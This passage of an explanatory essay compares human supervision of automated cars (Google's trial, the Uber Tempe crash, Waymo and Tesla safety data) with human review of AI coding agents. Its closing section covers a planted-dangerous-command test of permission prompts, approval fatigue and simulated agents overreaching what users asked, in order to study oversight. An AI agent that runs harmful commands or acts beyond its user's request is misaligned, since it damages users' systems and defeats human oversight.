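A fallback user may also have to deal with people whose instructions the software can't interpret. Under a British proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an ADSF-1 system could respond to instructions from police or other road safety agents by passing control to the user. The manufacturer could also arrange for remote help or let the officer drive. An officer who signals a car to stop may not expect a delay while the user takes over, so the system would also have to respond sensibly during the handover.

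Regulation 157 specifies many requirements in seconds and metres. Japan's representative explained, in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, that the new rules rely more on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This monitoring could provide data that simulator studies lack, if manufacturers report how long drivers take to respond, how many never respond, and how often a crash follows a takeover or a stop.

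## Why did Waymo and others skip partial automation?

Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in 2016, built a motorway system for commuters but never sold it. The people who tried it loved it, but Google said it dropped the system because of how they behaved at the wheel. BMW and Mercedes later gave up Level 3 because few customers wanted it.

### What the cameras recorded

The team had concentrated on motorways because they are easier to master. The car mainly has to stay in its lane, hold its speed and not hit the car in front, according to X, the Alphabet laboratory where the project began. By the autumn of 2012 the team thought it had finished, according to X's head, Astro Teller, in a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* (2015).

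Google then lent some of its Lexus test cars to employees who did not work on the project. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers drove to the motorway themselves, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They could take their hands off the wheel, but they knew that cameras were filming them and that Google would take the car away if they broke the rules. Urmson, the engineer who led the project, says in his talk *How a driverless car sees the road* that they also had two hours of training.

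Everyone said the car made commuting less tiring. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. A Porsche owner called the idea "completely stupid" on his first day but later wanted everyone to have such a car.

The recordings showed people texting, putting on make-up and curling their eyelashes. One man turned round twice at 65 mph, first for his laptop and then for a cable, to charge his phone. Another driver fell asleep at about 56 mph. John Krafcik, who became chief executive in 2015, said in a speech published by Waymo (2019) that the sleeping driver led the team to shut the project down after a few weeks of testing. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that the decision came a couple of days after the nap.

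### Accounts that differ

Google did not publish the trial as a study, so the details come from what executives and advisers said later. The company's 2015 account dates the trial to autumn 2012, while Urmson and Krafcik put it in 2013. According to *Dr AutoPilot and Mr Autopilot* (Niedermeyer, 2019), Lawrence Burns, a former General Motors executive who advised Google, wrote that the team tested the system in 2012 and dropped it by the end of that year. Urmson put the number of participants at 100, Krafcik said "dozens" and X said "a handful".

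The sleeping driver is central to Krafcik's version, but Urmson's talk and the company's 2015 account both describe the man with the laptop instead. Krafcik was not at the company during the trial, but he showed reporters the videos in 2017, so there is little doubt that the driver fell asleep, though it is less certain that this was the decisive event.

The accounts also differ over the level of automation. Automotive News Europe (2019) calls it "Level 3 testing", and in 2017 Krafcik described a system that would sound an alert when drivers needed to take over, as Level 3 systems do. In 2019 he said drivers had to keep their eyes on the road the whole time, which makes it Level 2. Business Insider compared it to Super Cruise, another Level 2 system.

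The trial was Level 2 according to its instructions, since SAE's levels describe what the designer expects of the driver, but the product Google had in mind may well have been Level 3. The recordings are therefore direct evidence of how people supervise, but only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a transition demand. Google's 2015 account supports its decision with a government study in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control, but that study appeared in August 2015, more than two years after the decision.

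### Too comfortable, too quickly

In his 2019 speech, Krafcik concluded from the trial that as driver assistance improves, people become more likely to rely on it too much. In the earlier formula, this means m rises as f falls. That is plausible, but it is not enough on its own to make the car and driver together more dangerous.

Urmson had made the same argument before Krafcik but drew a more modest conclusion. He said that drivers become less reliable as cars get better, so gradual improvements would probably not bring "the wins we really need". Gradual improvements could fall short in this way even if each one made driving somewhat safer. Urmson agreed when asked whether driver assistance was a dead end that would finish with someone climbing into the back seat, but he added that such systems could save many lives in the meantime.

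Urmson also gave a technical reason for starting afresh. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles, so an assistance system rarely has to act. A self-driving car makes about 1,000 decisions a mile, or 100 million over the same distance. But his example of driver assistance was emergency braking. A Level 2 system that steers continuously also has to make many decisions every mile, so his figures are little help in comparing Level 2 with Level 4.

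Google's next car had no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. Passengers in the two-seat prototype could start it or press a red button for a panic stop, according to a New York Times report reposted in Mbeya News' *Google’s Next Phase in Driverless Cars* (2014). Google limited the car to 25 mph and kept it off motorways. At that speed a car has about 15% of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph, and stopping in the road is much less dangerous. Google had removed the human driver and restricted the car to conditions where it could fail more safely, which fits Bainbridge's advice that a machine should stop itself where stopping is simple.

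The change applied to customers before it applied to Google's own staff. Pritchard (2014) reported in *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* that California law still required a test driver who could take immediate control, so the test versions had a wheel and pedals.

### How much the trial can show

The trial showed that some people will start ignoring a clear instruction to watch the road within weeks, even when their employer is filming them, but it could not show how many. If one of 100 participants fell asleep, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would do so over a similar period is from almost zero to about 5%. If "dozens" meant 24 participants, the upper limit would be about 21%.

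Google also had no comparison group. People text and put on make-up in ordinary cars, and tired commuters sometimes fall asleep in them. It is hard to imagine someone searching the back seat for a laptop at 65 mph without automation, but a fair test would have also filmed the same people driving themselves to work.

No crashes occurred, but that is weak evidence of safety. If 100 people each covered 40 motorway miles a day for 15 working days, they would total 60,000 miles. At the rate for manual driving, about 2 crashes per million miles, they would have an 89% chance of no crashes. Even at ten times that rate, the chance would be 30%. Google inferred the danger from the inattention it measured, and the accounts don't give figures for how often the software failed or how often drivers missed a failure.

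The choice of participants could have biased the result either way. Google employees may trust Google's software more than other people do, and volunteers with long commutes had good reason to want a rest. But unlike private owners, they had training and a personal promise to keep.

Accounts of the trial mention cameras and the threat of losing the car, but no alert when a driver looked away. Later systems have such alerts, and reminders eliminated the longest glances in Victor's track experiments. Drivers in the trial therefore probably looked away for longer than they would in a well-monitored Level 2 car. The trial provides no evidence about drivers who are watching and still fail to act, which was the harder problem to fix in Victor's experiments.

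The trial is worth taking seriously mainly because later, better-documented studies found something similar. Volunteers in Reagan's study also became less engaged within a month. Google was right that people would stop watching, but its evidence did not rule out a design that could keep them safe enough.

### The case for the leap

Hod Lipson, an engineer at Columbia University, and the technology writer Melba Kurman set out the argument in *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, an extract that Nautilus published after Google's decision. They accept that people and machines work well together in surgery and in airliners, and argue that such partnerships succeed when each side has clear and constant responsibilities. Under the carmakers' plan, the software would instead drive until something unexpected happened, then beep for the person to take over. Lipson and Kurman also argue that because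 driving is tedious, people would gladly hand over more of it than they should.

One of them had learned in naval officer training never to divide a critical task between two people, since each may assume the other will do it. Air France 447 is a poor example of this "split responsibility", though the extract uses it as one. The pilot flying announced at once that he had control, but he misread the situation.

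Lipson and Kurman's main evidence is Google's trial and a Virginia Tech experiment with 12 drivers on a test track. With lane centring on, seven of them (58%) watched a DVD for part of the trip. Over about three hours, drivers looked away from the road an estimated 33% of the time. But the researchers had encouraged them to bring phones, supplied food, films and reading material, and put a colleague in the car who watched a DVD himself. The experiment therefore shows how people behave on a closed track when researchers offer them distractions, and even then some drivers resisted.

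Driverless Future's *Supervising autonomous cars on autopilot* argues separately that assistance cannot evolve gradually into autonomy. If a car meets sudden heavy rain, it must cope until the driver is ready to take over, and a car that can do that can probably drive a long way in heavy rain. The argument has some merit, and the UN's Level 3 rules do require the software to handle sudden hazards alone. But slowing down and stopping within half a minute is easier than driving through a storm for an hour.

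### The case for gradual assistance

Carmakers planned to improve driver assistance first, then offer limited autonomy on expensive models, mostly for motorways, and bring it to cheaper cars as costs fell. Drivers would get some benefit before full autonomy was ready. In a hypothetical example Urmson himself gave, a braking system that prevented half of the accidents drivers fail to avoid would save about 17,000 American lives a year. Cicchino later found that emergency braking roughly halved rear-end crashes by Nissan Rogues on motorways.

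This is a strong case for systems that intervene while a person drives, but a much weaker one for lane centring and other features that turn the driver into a supervisor, since Cicchino found no convincing evidence that these prevent additional crashes. Lipson and Kurman's objections apply only to features the driver supervises. A carmaker could therefore have fitted emergency braking to every car and still skipped Levels 2 and 3.

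### Ford and Volvo

Ford announced in August 2016 that it would skip Level 3 and have a Level 4 car ready for ride-sharing in 2021, IHS Automotive reported. Ford thought Level 3 would confuse buyers and might cause a spike in crashes, according to *Ford Doubles Down on Self-Driving Cars*. Audi and Mercedes, however, considered Level 3 a solid starting point.

In February 2017 Bloomberg reported that Ford's engineers were dozing off while monitoring its test cars, despite buzzers, vibrating seats and a second engineer on board. Raj Nair, a senior Ford executive, said it was "human nature" to trust the vehicle more and more, according to The Drive. Ford then disputed that its engineers had been falling asleep (Ford Authority, *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars*, 2017). Nair's remark is better evidence of Ford's thinking than the disputed claim that engineers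 fell asleep.

The 2021 car never reached the public. In October 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the self-driving company it owned jointly with Volkswagen, after spending $1 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Ford argued that Level 2 and Level 3 systems would bring benefits sooner, according to TechYes' *Ford thinks driver assist is a safer bet than driverless cars* (2022). It hired about 600 Argo engineers to work on its own systems, Ford Authority (2023) reported, and came to focus mainly on BlueCruise, the system in the San Antonio crash. Ford no longer plans to build a Level 4 system itself, though it may partner with a company that has one.

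Ford now plans to sell Level 3 automation, which it once called too confusing. According to S&P Global, the system is due by 2028 as a paid option, first on an electric truck priced at about $30,000. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, called high-speed, eyes-off driving "a cooler problem" than full autonomy in cities. Lidar and software have improved since 2016, so Ford may have good reason to think a handover is safer now. But Ford explained the reversal in terms of what it could sell and when, and did not address its earlier worry about drivers.

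Volvo also said it would skip Level 3, but it sold Pilot Assist, the Level 2 system in Reagan's field trials. So for both companies, skipping Level 3 did not mean skipping intermediate autonomy.

### Money, sensors and liability

Google had reasons besides safety to skip partial automation. Alex Davies, who wrote a history of the industry, told Streetsblog (2021) that hardly anyone mentioned street safety when Google entered the field in 2009, and that the main attraction was the money in transport. Burns estimated that a company would earn $30 billion a year if it captured 10% of the 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year and made 10 cents a mile. A car that needs a licensed driver in the front seat cannot run as a driverless taxi or carry a blind passenger alone. In its 2015 account, Google said that the prospect of helping people who can't drive also influenced its decision.

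Ambition played a part too. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the carmakers' limited systems did not fit the company's mission of "being transformative". Urmson told the Rockefeller Foundation that people make more progress when they aim to change the world than when they seek a "minor delta improvement".

Google also had no car sales to protect. Carmakers could add driver assistance to models they already sold, and robotaxis threatened those sales. Google would have needed a carmaker to bring even its motorway system to market. Burns, whom the Cato Institute quotes, says Urmson and a colleague went to Detroit in early 2011 to look for one.

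Sensor costs also favoured taxis. Google's motorway system used cameras, radar, lidar and a large on-board computer. If this equipment cost $50,000, an assumed figure, it would add 83 cents a mile for a private owner driving 12,000 miles a year for five years, but only 20 cents a mile for a taxi covering 50,000 miles a year over the same period. Niedermeyer recounts that Elon Musk, whose company Tesla chose to sell a supervised system, called Google's lidar "too expensive" and full autonomy "a bridge too far".

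Liability concerns favored partial automation. Driverless Future pointed out in 2013 that keeping a supervising driver was the easiest legal solution for carmakers, because the driver remained responsible for what the software did. In 2014, California's regulators were still working out who would be liable when a driverless car crashed. Google took on more legal risk by removing the driver, so it probably didn't do so to avoid blame.

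Google's commercial motives make it hard to attribute its decision to safety alone. But most of them already existed in 2011, when Google was looking for a carmaker, and it still went on to build the motorway system and lend it to employees. The employee trial probably changed the company's mind about that product, even if the taxi business made the change much easier to accept.

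## Is it safer to develop autonomy in steps or in one leap?

Waymo and Tesla have both developed autonomy gradually, Waymo by expanding where its cars can drive alone and Tesla by reducing how much help its cars need. Waymo skipped partial automation. It removed the driver in one small area first, then added streets and cities. Tesla sold a system that works on most roads but needs the customer to supervise it, and set out to improve the software until nobody had to watch.

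The choice largely decides who supervises immature software, and how many people do it. Tesla's supervised system has about 1.1 million customers, according to *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post that compares Tesla and Waymo. Waymo also relies on human supervisors, but they are employees, whom it can select, train, film and dismiss. An American study counted 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police, and 25 of them happened while a person was supervising (Carrier Management, 2026). A company that wants to run cars without drivers has to test them with drivers first, and those drivers have much the same job as the owner of a Level 2 car.

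### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one safety driver. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

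| Time before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 second | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
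| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The safety driver's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. This was a lapse of attention, unlike the crashes on Victor's test track, where drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

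The software detected the pedestrian early enough but never correctly identified her. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although it trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

Uber's engineers had also limited the car's braking. They worried that false alarms would make it brake violently, so when it predicted a collision it waited one second for the safety driver to act but did not alert her. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements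 with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

In the earlier formula, H = f × m + a, the failure rate f describes only the machine. In Tempe, f also depended on the supervisor, because Uber left out safeguards on the assumption that somebody would be watching. An inattentive supervisor can therefore do harm without touching the controls, if the designers relied on that person when deciding which safeguards to leave out.

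Uber had meanwhile weakened its supervision. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash. Koopman and Osyk later advised companies to tighten supervision as their software matures.

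Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months later. It put two people in each car, monitored their attention live, switched on Volvo's emergency braking and limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A company can impose such changes on its employees within months, but a carmaker can't put a second person in every customer's car.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

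The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France 447, where public discussion concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

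The idea fits Tempe only partly. The safety driver broke a clear rule, and most people would hold her responsible. But the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber already knew that other safety drivers had used their phones. Punishing her also did not restore the emergency braking or the second person in the car. Her case has elements of both situations that Koopman distinguishes in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. He would hold a worker accountable for an avoidable mistake, such as arriving drunk, but thinks it unjust to scapegoat one whom the system put in a position where a mistake was inevitable.

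Blame also affects how safe the next machine will be. If only the supervisor is held responsible, the developer has less reason to prevent failures or help supervisors catch them. The problem is probably worse when the supervisor is a customer, because no employer is responsible for training or checking on them.

### What remote staff do

Driverless services still employ people to help the cars. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* explains that when a Waymo meets a problem it can't solve, it looks for a safe place to stop and contacts remote staff, who advise the car but don't steer it. The same source puts the number of remote staff on duty at about 70, for a fleet of between 2,000 and just over 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 30 to 45 cars, too many for anyone to watch continuously.

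Koopman distinguishes supervisors from deciders, two jobs that people often confuse. A supervisor has to notice unprompted that something is wrong. A decider only has to answer when the car prompts them, for example to say whether a traffic light is red or whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus, so they don't need to stay vigilant for hours. If the car is stationary, taking 20 seconds to understand the scene delays traffic, but at 45 mph the car would travel a quarter of a mile in that time.

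Remote help works only for problems that the car recognises. In Tempe the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before it happened, so a remote worker would have been no help. A driverless car must be able to handle sudden hazards without remote help.

Remote staff can also give wrong answers. Koopman points out that their mistakes have already triggered incidents on the road, although the industry says they have no responsibility for safety. Their help must affect what the car does, or the car wouldn't need to request it. As an invented example, if a car requested help once every 100 miles, remote staff answered 1% of requests wrongly, and one wrong answer in 1,000 injured somebody, there would be 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. That is small compared with what human drivers cause, but it would be a noticeable share of the total for a very safe car.

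A driverless car that stops to ask for help can cause harm that doesn't show up in crash statistics. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report to the government.

### Waymo's record

The best independent comparison so far is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the descriptions of Waymo's crashes, judged which ones a person would normally have reported to the police, and compared them with police records for human drivers in the same four cities. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

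Carrier Management reports that the main comparison is based on 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200. The researchers would have had to leave out more than 130 reportable crashes by mistake to create the whole difference. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than the human rate would predict in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

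Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, and it covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Rates are per million miles, and the human figures exclude motorways.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

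These figures depend on several choices by Waymo. It raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The choice of comparison matters a great deal because the human injury rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, but Waymo's overall rate is well below even the Phoenix figure.

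The figures for human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Quartz (2026) also notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. And 271 million miles is too few to compare deaths, since the national rate implies only about three over that distance.

Waymo's advantage has held up as its service has grown. Waymo says a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. After nearly five times as many miles, the reductions are 96% and 93%. If its software could handle only the streets where it began, these reductions should have shrunk as it expanded into new cities.

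Waymo has nonetheless had to correct its software repeatedly. It issued a recall in February 2024 after two cars hit the same towed pickup truck, another in 2025 after cars ran into gates and chains, and another that December after cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Federal regulators investigated the gate collisions and the school bus violations. As the towed truck collisions illustrate, every car in a driverless fleet can make the same mistake. An update can also correct every car, but a company may learn of the fault only after several cars have made the mistake.

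Removing the driver in a small area also doesn't guarantee a good result. Waymo and Cruise both did this, but in Chen and Shladover's San Francisco figures, Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that its own cars are safe, but weaker evidence that the method works in general.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars with safety monitors on board. It has since expanded to five other cities in Texas and Florida, according to NDTV Profit's *Tesla Cybercab* (2026). Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision by August 2026. In September some of Tesla's Model Y robotaxis still had human backup drivers, according to The Business Times' *Musk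 pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service*.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit covers how Tesla decided that a car without permanent manual controls complies with federal vehicle standards, so its outcome will provide little evidence of how well the car drives.

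Tesla's driverless operation is still small. NDTV Profit counts more than 200 of its robotaxis without a safety driver, compared with more than 4,000 Waymos. Tesla's head of AI told investors earlier in 2026 that the service had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* puts the total at one million miles by September.

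These totals are too low to prove much. Human drivers in Austin have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's data. If Tesla's cars were as dangerous, they would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. Tesla would need about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were safer. Tesla has pointed out that its Austin service has had no fatal accident, but at the national death rate a service would have about a 99% chance of no deaths in a million miles. Uber's test cars had driven the 11-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, some 560,000 miles, when one killed the pedestrian.

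"Notable" is Tesla's own word, which is another reason for caution. People have also circulated videos of one of its robotaxis pushing through plastic bollards. The Business Times reported that former employees who trained the software had told Reuters it still struggled with basic manoeuvres. In October 2026 regulators began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). They had four reports and knew of no crashes, and had not yet decided whether the claim had merit.

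*The Handoff Problem (Updated)* claims that Tesla's Austin service with monitors crashed six times as often as human-driven taxis, but does not show how it calculated that figure. Even a reliable figure would not be comparable with Waymo's. The crash rate of a car with a monitor is affected by crashes the monitor prevents, fails to prevent or causes, while Waymo's published rate covers only cars with nobody at the wheel. The two services also drive on different streets, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. A fair comparison would need Tesla's driverless miles and crashes for each city, counted using Waymo's definitions.

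### Can a dangerous middle period pay for itself?

The best-known case for early deployment is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. They simulated hundreds of possible futures in which regulators either allowed self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly every future, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Early cars prevent some deaths at once, and experience on the road can help later cars improve faster.

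Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars were already safer than people when they went on sale, so they had no early harm to justify. Supporters of supervised systems sometimes stretch the argument to cover a period in which the cars are no safer than manual driving, or are more dangerous. This version needs a further condition. Let k be the extra deaths per year during the middle period, T its length in years, g the deaths per year that the finished system will prevent, and D the number of years by which early deployment brings it forward. Early deployment saves lives overall only if

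g × D > k × T

Suppose supervised cars cause 200 extra deaths a year for five years, and the finished system prevents 10,000 a year. Early deployment then saves lives overall if it brings the finished system forward by more than about five weeks. With a benefit this large, almost any early harm looks acceptable as long as early deployment brings the finished system forward at all. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether developers need customers to supervise their cars in order to learn.

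Waymo's history suggests that they don't. By 2020 it was offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, and it had never sold a supervised system. Developers can also collect data while people drive by hand, comparing what the software would have done with what the driver did. Tesla could reply that its cars rely on cameras alone, which are cheaper than Waymo's sensors but may need far more data. It could add that a cheaper system could eventually reach more people. If so, D might be positive for Tesla even though Waymo managed without customers' help. Nobody has shown this, and it would require Tesla's system to become as safe as Waymo's.

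Early deployment can also delay the finished system, which would make D negative. After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there. The formula also adds up deaths without distinguishing people who chose the risk, such as Tesla customers who supervise its software, from people who didn't, such as pedestrians who share the road with it.

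### What Tesla's arrival changes

Tesla began with a system that needed constant supervision and now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, which counts against some critics' claim that driver assistance could never develop gradually into autonomy. But it does this in only a few cities, and its last step looked much like Waymo's. It started in one city with safety monitors on board, removed them from some cars and then expanded. Its ordinary customers still have to supervise their cars.

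Tesla's success, if it lasts, would not show whether the years of supervision by customers were safe, because a company can end up with the same good system whether or not that period was harmful. It also would not prove that Tesla needed those years.

Tesla, however, could provide the comparison this debate lacks, because it has run the same model of car in the same city with and without a person on board to intervene. If it published the crashes and miles for both, along with the software versions and the streets driven, researchers could test directly whether removing the person makes the car safer. They would have to account for Tesla removing its human monitors first where it trusted the software most.

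## How well do people check AI-written code and agent actions?

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are AI agents that write and change software. The user describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or needs help. One instruction sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

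A person can check this work at three points.

| Check | What the person sees | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A description of what the agent intends to do | Anything the agent does that the plan doesn't mention |
| Approving each action | A permission prompt with one command or file edit | Harm that the prompt doesn't reveal |
| Reviewing finished code | The changes, usually as a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the shared code | Damage from commands the agent has already run |

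### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct test of the second check. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

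Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers stopped.

The drop in the detection rate from 17% to 5% looks like the vigilance decrement, but fatigue is the smaller part of the problem. Testers already missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on (m in the earlier formula). This rose to about 95%, so a tired tester let through only about a seventh more dangerous commands than a fresh one.

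Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have included more people who click through quickly.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, the test also can't show how much the ability to notice one varies between testers. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or one tester in seven may have read every prompt and would have caught nearly anything. In the second case, an employer could find those people and assign them the checking. Planting several commands per tester would help distinguish these possibilities, although anyone who caught the first would be on guard for the next.

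Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to justify replacing most permission prompts. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that people tire of approving actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

The testers weren't working on their own code, and a bad command couldn't harm them. Some may have approved it for that reason, much as two drivers on Victor's test track said they had decided not to intervene. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers protecting their own systems might therefore catch more than 13.6%. But the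 planted command was blatant, and the testers knew they were being evaluated. Both should have helped them catch it.

### What approval rates can show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the tool presents. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

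A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 approval requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer who rejected only those would approve 99%, more than real users do. Two other reviewers might each approve 97%. One rejects the 10 harmful requests and 20 others that didn't suit the task. The other rejects 30 at random and, on average, catches less than one of the harmful ones. Only somebody who knows which requests were harmful can distinguish these reviewers, so the planted command is much better evidence than the 97% approval rate.

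The rejection rate for plans is ambiguous in a similar way. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. The 39% figure shows that people think about plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one. Anthropic didn't plant any dangerous steps to test that.

Users' settings are clearer evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop judging requests because there are too many. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched permission checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of command-line users had written their own rules allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run.

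Salerno and colleagues conducted 18 interviews with practitioners and a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving everything individually would defeat the purpose, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

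In the same survey, 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Yet 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which should have stood out if they were checking that way. The testers were a different group, and people who answer a survey about permissions may care more about them than most. Even so, the gap is large enough to make people's own reports weak evidence of how carefully they check.

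### Prompts that a careful reader can't judge

Some failures of user review have little to do with attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and people's files, and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. At least six reports involved both. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

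Norman complained that cockpit automation gives its supervisors poor feedback, and the same complaint applies to AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Agents provide more informative displays, such as a preview of the changes, mainly for file edits and plans.

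People can do considerably better when the actions are few and the prompts describe them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and Yan's figures imply that it blocked about 60% of those seven.

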